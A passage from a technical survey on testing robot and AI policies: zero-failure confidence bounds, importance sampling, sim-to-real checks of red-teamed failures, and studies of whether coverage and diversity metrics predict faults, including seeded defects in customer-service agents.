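If a robot passes all n tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n for small rates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives exact limits of 13.9% after 20 passes and 5.8% after 50. Many experiments on real robots are about this size, so a robot could pass every test and still have a fairly high failure rate.

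The amount of testing needed grows quickly when failures are rare but serious. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

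The bound also treats all failures alike. A robot that fetches ten mugs of hot coffee a day and drops one in 1,000 will spill coffee about once every 100 days. A family might accept the robot failing to fetch a mug that often, but not spilling hot coffee, so testers need a lower limit for the more harmful failures.

### When the bound applies

The tests must be drawn independently from the distribution of interest, such as the situations the robot will meet in homes. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) makes simulated runs independent by resetting everything before each one and drawing a new starting state and new noise.

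This is harder on a real robot, where runs may share a room, an operator or a worn gripper. In an extreme case, a tester does about 100 runs in each of 46 rooms, and every run in a room has the same result. The roughly 4,600 passes then count as only 46 independent tests, and the 99% limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the argument also holds only if neither the system nor how people use it changes after testing, so retraining the policy would restart the count.

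A suite built by a search meets neither condition, for the same reason that it distorts estimates of undiscovered failure modes. A language model given the same prompt each time may produce independent scenes, but it draws them from its own distribution. A bound based on those scenes doesn't apply to homes, where dim rooms or glossy tables may be much more common.

Reweighting, also called *importance sampling*, can correct for this. If P is the probability of a situation in deployment and q is its probability in the suite, each failure counts P/q times:

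estimated failure rate = (1/N) × [sum over failed tests of P/q]

Suppose half of 1,000 tests contain the trigger for the dropped mug, and only those 500 tests fail. The trigger occurs in 0.1% of tasks in homes, so each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate in homes is then 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.1%.

The ordinary zero-failure bound no longer applies after reweighting. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement. They mix the targeted tests with tests from the deployment distribution, which keeps every weight below a maximum W. With confidence 1 − a, the failure rate is then at most

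Z + √(2V × ln(2/a)/N) + 7W × ln(2/a)/(3(N − 1))

where Z is the reweighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. If half of the tests come from the deployment distribution, W is 2. If no test fails, Z and V are both zero and only the last term remains. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with 99% confidence would then take about 24,700 passes, more than five times as many as with ordinary random tests.

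Reweighting is more useful when the targeted tests do find failures. In a simulated test of a car braking behind another, the reweighted bound's error shrank roughly as 1/N, while the ordinary bound's error shrank only as 1/√N.

Testers need to know both P and q to use this method, but they usually know neither for scenes written by a language model. They could label the scenes by factor and reweight each combination of factors, but this works only if the generated scenes resemble real ones in every other way that affects the robot. Reweighting also can't supply missing scenes. He and colleagues, who use the same weights to correct their risk-based training data, note this limit for scenarios that were never selected.

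### Checking simulated failures against reality

Even with the right distribution, a simulated failure may come from the simulator rather than the policy. The most direct check is to recreate the situation with a real robot.

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for object shapes that make a robot's policy fail. Their method moves a few points on a 3D model of an object, runs the policy on the new shape in simulation and keeps the shapes that cause the most failures. They 3D-printed two plugs from a task in which the robot inserts a plug into a socket, and ran 40 real trials with each. They also printed a mustard bottle and a screwdriver for a grasping task, and ran 20 trials with each.

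| Object | Real success, original shape | Real success, altered shape |
|---|---|---|
| Plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% |
| Plug, second shape | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

The real results were close to those in simulation, where the policy had succeeded with the two altered plugs 25% and 45% of the time. The failures could also be used to improve the policy. After further training on each plug in simulation, its real success rate rose to 90% on the first and 82.5% on the second.

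This is strong evidence that these four failures are real, but it doesn't show what share of the other simulated failures would also occur in reality. Goel and colleagues warn that simulators only approximate contact and friction, so the results may not carry over to other tasks. It is also unknown how often a robot would encounter a plug with either of these shapes, and such encounters may be rare.

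*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures without a physics simulator. It uses an image generator to edit real camera images, for example by changing the lighting or adding a person beside the table, and measures how far the policy's embedding of each edited image is from those of normal images. If 40% of the edited images are unusually far away, it predicts a success rate of 60%. It sets the distance threshold so that this rule gives the correct success rate under normal conditions, about 65%.

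More than 500 trials on a real robot tested the predictions for two policies under 12 changed conditions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points. Some of this error is probably noise, because a success rate based on 20 trials has a standard error of up to 11 points. The method can't detect changes that don't appear in an image, such as a heavier object.

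Majumdar and colleagues then collected new demonstrations for one policy under the three conditions where it was predicted to perform worst: blue light, a different table height and a blue background. Retraining made the policy two to seven times as successful under these conditions. It also became two to five times as successful with other lighting and background colours, for which they had collected no new data. A tester who already knew that the policy failed in blue light might therefore have learned little more about how to fix it by finding that it also failed in red light.

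Both studies focused on conditions the researchers expected to cause trouble. The in-car vision study instead sampled 53 rendered scenes at random from both passing and failing tests. Including passing tests can also reveal real failures that the simulation missed. Its researchers rebuilt the scenes in a real car with three people, a baby doll and real luggage. They compared the vision system's answers on the rendered and real images for 12 features of each scene, such as whether the driver wore a seat belt. In 89% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. Most of the differences involved partly hidden luggage or a seat belt over a black shirt.

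This figure is a weaker measure of whether failures recur than it seems, because two correct answers count as agreement. A system that is usually right will score highly even if its few errors don't recur. The remaining 11% amounts to about 70 differences across 53 scenes. Since one wrong answer was enough to fail a scene, many scenes could have passed in one version and failed in the other. The share of failing scenes that also failed in the real car would have been more informative.

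Running the same test in several simulators is a cheaper check than a real trial. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) tested lane-keeping software and counted a failure as valid if it occurred in all three simulators. On average, 47% of the failures found using one simulator were valid, compared with 70% when the search used two at once. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than a real trial because they may share the same error. A tester who discards every failure the simulators disagree on may also lose a real one that only the most accurate simulator reproduced.

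## Do the measures track the failures found?

Coverage and diversity scores would be very useful if suites with higher scores reliably exposed more of a policy's failure modes. To check this, researchers score many suites, run them and see whether the scores rise with the number of failures or faults found. The result depends heavily on how they build the suites and count the failures.

### Suites of equal size

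Coverage and the number of faults found both tend to rise with the number of tests, as in Qin and colleagues' pooled suites. In the mug example, ten random tests cover about 48% of the pairs of values and include an average of 1.6 of the three triggers. A hundred cover almost all the pairs and include an average of 2.8 triggers. Across suites of both sizes, pair coverage would look like a good predictor of failures, and so would the number of tests with the mug on the left, which is unrelated to the triggers.

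Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, separated the effect of code coverage from that of suite size for ordinary software. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests for five large Java programs, with 1,000 suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on). A tool then made small changes to each program, such as negating a condition, and they counted how many of the altered versions each suite detected. When they ignored suite size, coverage had a moderate to high correlation with detection. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and it was no stronger for stricter kinds of coverage. They concluded that coverage helps to find the under-tested parts of a program but is a poor target.

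Holmes later questioned this design with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They consider it unrealistic to study random suites of fixed size, and ask instead whether tests chosen to raise coverage find more faults than the same number of tests chosen at random.

Random suites of 16 mug tests usually cover between about 58% and 70% of the pairs, while a covering array of 16 tests covers all of them. The array might therefore find more failures than the random suites, even if coverage among the random suites did not predict how many failures they find. A fair test would compare the array with random suites of 16 tests.

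### Independent counts and known faults

The rule for counting failures also has to be independent of the measure. Suppose a tester scores diversity by the gripper's path and counts failure modes by clustering the same paths. Suites with more varied paths will then tend to have more clusters, whatever caused the failures, so part of the correlation between diversity and failure modes will come from computing both from the same paths.

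Finally, researchers need to know which failures a suite could have found. They can plant defects, or run every test in a small space, as Wan and Wang did with their 400 combinations of damaged images and texts. They can also choose tests using some policies and count failures on others, so that a suite gets no credit for fitting one policy's quirks. In their cross-tests of Q-DEG, Zhao and colleagues measured how well policies performed after fine-tuning, not how many of a policy's faults each suite exposed, so those tests don't provide this check.

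### A surgical robot in simulation

*Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares coverage with the number of different failures for a simulated eye-surgery robot. The robot has five motors and a conventional controller, not a learned policy. It must withdraw a needle from inside the eye in a straight line through an entry port with a radius of 0.5 mm. Two angles and an insertion depth fix the starting position. A run fails if the needle's tip enters or crosses the wall of the eye anywhere except the port, or if the simulation crashes.

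The researchers sorted the failures into seven patterns, according to the regions the needle's tip passed through up to the first violation. In the most common pattern, the tip goes directly from the inside of the eye into the wall. In a much rarer one, it leaves correctly through the port and then hits the wall from outside. The patterns are based on the needle's path and coverage only on its starting position, so the number of patterns and the coverage are not linked by definition.

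To measure coverage, they divided each angle into 119 steps and the depth into 7, giving 99,127 cells. The reference grid included only the 5,075 cells where the robot can start. If the infeasible cells had been counted too, a suite that covered every feasible cell would have scored about 5%.

They then combined three ways of choosing tests with three ways of describing the starting position. They chose tests by random sampling, by trying every point on a regular grid, or by a genetic search for failures. They described the starting position by the two angles and the depth (task coordinates), by the tip's x, y and z position (Cartesian coordinates), or by a compressed version of the motor settings.

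| Search | Coordinates | Tests | Coverage | Failures | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Task | 18,412 | 52% | 624 | 6 |
| | Cartesian | 18,412 | 51% | 943 | 1 |
| | Compressed | 18,412 | 50% | 409 | 1 |
| Traversal | Task | 5,075 | 100% | 458 | 3 |
| | Cartesian | 3,846 | 48% | 384 | 3 |
| | Compressed | 30,027 | 56% | 1,000 | 2 |
| Genetic | Task | 18,412 | 12% | 16,477 | 7 |
| | Cartesian | 18,412 | 21% | 12,526 | 2 |
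| | Compressed | 18,412 | 9% | 14,408 | 2 |

The 18,412 tests are four runs of 4,603, the number of passes needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with 99% confidence. The failures and patterns come from all four runs together, but the coverage is the average for a single run.

Across the nine rows, coverage has a rank correlation of −0.03 with the number of patterns and 0.15 with the number of failures. These correlations don't rule out a real relationship, because there are only nine combinations and their numbers of tests differ. Some individual comparisons are more informative.

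The fairest comparison is between random sampling in task coordinates and in Cartesian coordinates. Each suite had 18,412 tests and covered about half of the grid. The Cartesian suite produced about 50% more failures (943 compared with 624), but they all followed the same pattern, while 15 of the task-coordinate failures followed rarer patterns. At that rate, the Cartesian suite should have produced about 23 rarer failures, so chance is not a plausible explanation for its having none.

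One likely reason is that sampling evenly in space puts far fewer tests near the port than sampling evenly by depth does. The possible needle directions form a cone with its point at the port, and the seventh of the cone's depth nearest the point contains only 1/343 of its volume. In the researchers' plots, the failures from random Cartesian tests also came from only one of the two main failure regions.

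### Correcting for the number of tests

The traversal in task coordinates visited every cell but found only three patterns, while random tests found six. The random suite had 3.6 times as many tests, which weakens this result as evidence against coverage.

The pattern counts make a rough correction possible. If a pattern occurs k times in 18,412 tests, a random selection of 5,075 of those tests misses it with probability of about

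(1 − 5,075/18,412)^k = 0.724^k

The six patterns occurred 609, 5, 3, 2, 4 and 1 times. Adding up their chances of appearing gives

1.00 + 0.80 + 0.62 + 0.48 + 0.72 + 0.28 = 3.9

On average, 5,075 random tests would have found about four patterns, and finding three would not have been unusual. Most of the apparent advantage of random testing comes from the larger budget.

The coverage figures also need correcting. Each random run left about 48% of the cells empty. If every cell were equally hard to reach, about 5% of the cells (0.48^4) would stay empty in all four runs, and more would if some cells were harder to reach than others. The four runs together therefore covered between 52% and 95% of the grid, so it would be misleading to say that six patterns appeared at 52% coverage.

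The traversal ran one test in each cell and missed four patterns, so a pass in a cell did not mean that the whole cell was safe. The uniformity hypothesis is therefore false for this grid, even though the grid has more than 5,000 cells and only three factors.

The genetic search kept its advantage after the same correction. A random selection of 5,075 of its tests would contain about six patterns, although this estimate is rougher because the tests in a genetic search depend on one another. But the search also began with more information, because Jiang and colleagues used the results of earlier exploratory tests to choose its starting point. It then used each failure to guide later tests. Its low coverage shows that a search with this information can find many kinds of failure in a small part of the space, but not that a search without it could do the same. In the other two coordinate systems,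 the genetic search found only two patterns.

A second experiment had almost equal budgets. The researchers transferred the task to a Kinova arm with seven joints and tested only the planned movements, without simulating how the arm carried them out.

| Search on the Kinova arm | Tests | Coverage | Planner found no path | Planned path was unsafe | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68,918 | 63.8% | 8,204 | 3,615 | 17.2% |
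| Traversal | 68,334 | 100% | 8,229 | 3,067 | 16.5% |

The formula for random placement predicts 63.5% coverage, close to the 64% that the random tests reached, so they were spread over the cells about as evenly as expected by chance. Raising coverage to 100% did not increase the number of failures found. The traversal may have found more kinds of failure, but the study doesn't report the failure patterns for this robot.

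### Estimating the patterns not yet seen

The eye-surgery counts also offer a rare check on Chao1, the estimate of how many failure modes exist in total. Among the random tests in task coordinates, one pattern occurred once and one occurred twice, which gives

6 + 1²/(2 × 1) = 6.5 patterns

Chao1 estimates a minimum, so this suggests that at least one more pattern exists. The genetic search found a seventh.

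The random Cartesian tests give a very different result. No pattern occurred exactly once, so the estimated total is just the one pattern observed, and the estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new pattern is 0/943. A tester with only these results would have been confident that the robot had one kind of failure, although at least six others existed.

This is a milder form of the glossy-table problem from the mug example. The Cartesian sampler could in principle reach the other patterns, and two of them appeared when the researchers traversed a regular Cartesian grid, but it reached them too rarely for any to appear in 18,412 tests. An estimate of zero undiscovered patterns is therefore more convincing if a second generator that samples the space differently gives the same result.

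### A defective and a patched controller

The researchers also knew of one real defect in advance. An earlier version of the controller could malfunction when two of its motors approached their physical limits, and a later version patched this. They tested both versions with 18,412 random tests and 18,412 tests from the genetic search.

| Search | Controller | Failure rate, all tests | Failures near the motor limits |
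|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Defective | 3.33% | 47 of 775 (6.1%) |
| | Patched | 3.39% | 32 of 753 (4.2%) |
| Genetic | Defective | 91.26% | 10,219 of 10,698 (95.5%) |
| | Patched | 89.49% | 9,432 of 10,062 (93.7%) |

Under random testing, the defective controller had a slightly lower failure rate than the patched one. It failed more often near the motor limits, but there were so few tests there that the difference could easily be chance. The genetic search put about 14 times as many tests near the limits. In that search, the defective controller's overall failure rate was 1.8 percentage points higher than the patched one's, a gap several times larger than the variation between runs would explain.

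This is reasonable evidence that targeted tests help detect a rare defect. It is less clear what a tester who didn't know about the patch would have learned. The patched controller still failed 89% of the genetic search's tests, and Jiang and colleagues could not tell which individual failures the defect caused. The search also adapts to the controller under test, so the two versions faced different situations. Running one fixed suite on both versions would remove that difference.

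Coverage could not have revealed the defect, since a suite has the same coverage on both controllers. A study of whether coverage predicts whether a suite detects defects would need many suites with different coverage and more than one defect.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers have studied these correlations most thoroughly in image classifiers. The networks they tested were small by current standards and labelled one image at a time, so the results are now mainly of historical interest for robotics.

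Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, examined neuron coverage and related measures on 100 networks. They found little relationship between coverage and a network's resistance to small, deliberate changes to its images. They compared networks and not only suites for one network, so their question differs somewhat from whether a suite finds faults.

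Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested the link with faults more directly. For each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 images, they drew 60 random suites and compared each suite's diversity and coverage scores with the number of faults it revealed. The rank correlation between geometric diversity and faults was mostly between 0.25 and 0.39. Most correlations for neuron coverage and its variants were not statistically significant. The number of images can't explain the result for geometric diversity, because the suites compared were of equal size. The relationship is weak, though, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ranks.

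They counted each cluster of similar misclassified images as one fault. In preliminary tests, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the number of misclassified images. To check that the clusters were meaningful, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one cluster at a time. The retrained networks classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images from that cluster correctly, but only 28% and 30% of the images from other clusters. The clusters therefore correspond at least roughly to faults that need separate repairs.

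However, the fault clusters and the diversity score both used features from the same image encoder, VGG-16, which could by itself create a correlation. To check for this, the researchers grouped all the images, including correctly classified ones, and found that suites covering more of these groups did not reveal more faults. This makes it less likely that the shared encoder alone explains the correlation. Building the fault clusters with a different encoder would have been a cleaner test.

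Later work did not strengthen the case for neuron coverage. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier study with more data and a larger network. Searches guided by coverage found fewer failures than searches that used the network's gradients, which indicate how to change an image to cause an error. Networks retrained on generated images that raised coverage also did not differ significantly in quality from networks retrained on generated images that left it unchanged.

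The basic measure can reach its maximum too easily. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, found that standard test sets activated every neuron in two of their five networks when any output above zero counted as activation. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduced the coverage of those two networks to 24% and 14%. The threshold, like the size of a cell on a table, should therefore be fixed in advance.

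### A strong correlation in driving tests

Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, report a much stronger correlation for self-driving software. Their method, called TISA, describes each test by features such as speed and distance, selects the features that best predict whether a test fails, and places all the tests on a two-dimensional map. It then calculates three scores:

- the area that all the tests occupy
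- that area as a share of the area that possible tests could occupy (coverage)
- the area of the regions where failing tests outnumber passing ones

The study used two existing collections of simulated driving tests, of 28,964 and 5,639 tests. About 45% of the tests in each collection were failures. The study drew 30 suites of 2,500 tests from each collection and compared each suite's scores with its number of failures.

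Only the area of the failing regions had a strong and statistically significant correlation with failures in both collections. The total area had a very weak correlation, and coverage had a moderate one that was not significant. Of the older measures, the average distance between tests did fairly well but was not significant in both collections. An entropy score correlated positively with failures in one collection and negatively in the other.

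The strong result is little evidence that diverse suites find more failures. The researchers fixed the share of failures in each suite in advance, from 5% to 75%, and filled the rest with passing tests. As the share rises, failing tests occupy more of the map and outnumber passing tests in more places, so the area of the failing regions almost inevitably grows. A tester also has to run the tests to compute that area, and by then already knows the number of failures.

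The area may still help describe how widely the failures are spread. For prediction, the total area and the coverage are more relevant because a tester could calculate them for a new suite once the map exists, but these are the two scores with weak or uncertain results. Even they are not fully independent of the failures here, because the method used the tests' outcomes to draw the map.

### Seeded defects in conversational agents

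*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) reports the most direct recent test with seeded defects. It tested language-model agents that handle customer service for an airline and a shop, not robots, but a robot tester who has retrained a policy faces the same question of whether a generated suite would detect that something had broken.

For the airline, a language model extracted 30 requirements from the company's policy document. It wrote three scenarios for each: a routine request, an edge case, and an unusual but harmless request that might confuse the agent. It also gave the simulated customers eight different personalities. The 90 scenarios cover every combination of requirement and scenario type.

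Yadav then introduced seven defects, one at a time. A suite counted as detecting a defect if its pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero. The generated suite detected one of the seven. Neither a suite of 50 hand-written tasks nor random selections of 50 generated scenarios detected any.

Much of this result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a suite has N tests and a defect can affect only some of them. If b of the affected tests passed before, the worst the defect can do is make all b fail. The largest drop in the pass rate that it can cause is therefore

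ceiling = b/N

The table shows the generated airline suite. All the drops are in percentage points, and a negative drop means that the pass rate rose.

| Defect | Tests traced to it | Ceiling | Drop, whole suite | Drop, traced tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rule deleted | 0 of 90 | 0 | 4 | – |
| A rule reversed | 3 of 90 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancellation tool removed | 12 of 90 | 9 | 8 | 67 |
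| Agent always transfers to a human | 9 of 90 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Policy document cut to its first 40% | 51 of 90 | 49 | 2 | 8 |
| Tool parameter renamed | not traceable | – | 10 | – |
| Conversation history cut to four turns | not traceable | – | −4 | – |

Removing the cancellation tool affected 12 tests, eight of which had passed before. All eight then failed, but they make up only 9% of the 90-test suite, so they could not exceed the threshold on their own. In the hand-written suite, the same defect caused failures in all three affected tasks that had passed before, yet the total number of passes rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because other tasks happened to go better. Chance also inflated the original result, since two of the three earlier passes did not recur when Yadav repeated the affected hand-written tasks.

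The same limit applies to robots. Suppose an update makes the mug robot start dropping mugs, while its other two failure modes stay the same. Only 15 of the 1,024 situations change from a pass to a failure, so even a complete suite's pass rate falls by 1.5 percentage points. Adding varied tests of other situations increases N without changing b, so a more diverse suite can have a lower ceiling.

Scoring each cell separately avoids this dilution. Among the 12 tests that involved the missing tool, the pass rate fell by 67 points. But a tester who doesn't know what changed has to check every cell. With 30 requirements and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, an average of 1.5 cells would look worse even if nothing had broken. With only three scenarios per requirement, each run once, most real changes would also be hard to distinguish from chance.

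### Which kind of diversity helped

The generated suite detected only one defect, which made the agent transfer every customer to a human. The drop of 14 points exceeded the ceiling of 10 because the defect also changed conversations whose scenario descriptions had no link to it. In the hand-written airline tasks, the share of conversations with a transfer rose from 36% to 84%. The grid had no cell for this behaviour, so its coverage of requirements could not predict the effect.

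The choice of oracle also mattered. Checking the final state of the company's records showed little difference, because an agent that gave up changed nothing, which was sometimes the correct outcome. A language model that read the conversations detected the problem. Similarly, a robot that never moves could pass any test in which the correct response is to stay still.

Yadav compared suites of 30 scenarios to find out which kind of diversity helped. The suite with only routine requests detected none of the seven defects. Twenty random suites that mixed all three kinds of scenario detected the transfer defect five times and another defect once. The unusual scenarios gave the agent more occasions to transfer a customer, which plausibly explains the difference.

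However, the evidence is very thin. There was only one suite of routine requests, and at least 14 of the 20 mixed suites also detected nothing, so a mixed suite picked at random would have had at least a 70% chance of doing no better. The mixed suites also covered different requirements, so the suites differed in more than the kind of scenario. In the shop, neither kind of suite detected either of the two defects tested.

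The results for customer personalities are even harder to interpret. The table counts detections in 20 random suites for each number of personalities, with seven defects per suite.

| Personalities | Scenarios per suite | Detections out of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 11 | 2 |
| 2 | about 23 | 6 |
| 4 | about 45 | 22 |
| 8 | 50 | 11 |

Detections rose elevenfold when the number of personalities increased from one to four, but the suites also became four times as large. Detections then halved between four and eight personalities, while suite size barely changed. These results give no evidence that more personalities helped once the suites were of similar size.

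### The missing robot experiment

A robot version of this study would need a policy with many known defects. Hawkins and Alexander's experiment with seven seeded faults in a simulated car is the closest precedent, but most of those faults were too easy to find. For a VLA, researchers could create defects that vary in kind and rarity, for example by removing every demonstration with a glossy table from the training data, shifting the camera's calibration when the light is dim, or weakening the grip in one part of the workspace. Some defects should depend on one factor and others on two or three, and some should affect how the robot follows instructions.

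The researchers could generate a pool of 5,000 feasible scenes with several generators, then run the original policy and 20 defective versions three times on every scene. This would be less wasteful than running each suite separately. The 315,000 rollouts would take about 1,750 hours at 20 seconds each, so 20 machines could finish them in four days. Training the defective versions would take extra time.

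They could then draw thousands of suites of, say, 200 scenes from the pool. For each suite they would compute position coverage, pair and triple coverage, text and image diversity, and the spread of the original policy's embeddings. A suite would count as detecting a defect if the defective policy failed significantly more often than the original on the same scenes, either overall or within a cell chosen in advance. This rule doesn't depend on any of the diversity measures, and the number of defects to find is known.

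Random suites might all have similar scores, so for each measure the researchers would also build suites that score as high as possible and compare them with random suites of 200 scenes. They could choose the cell sizes, encoders and values of t using half of the defects, and report results for the other half. Repeating the experiment with a different VLA would show whether the best measure for one policy is also the best for another.

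Even a clear result would apply mainly to defects like the planted ones. A policy's natural weaknesses may have more diffuse causes than a missing set of demonstrations or a miscalibrated camera. The researchers could also use the pool to study these weaknesses, by recording which scenes the original policy fails but a second, independently trained policy passes. Each suite would then have a second score, based on these natural failures.
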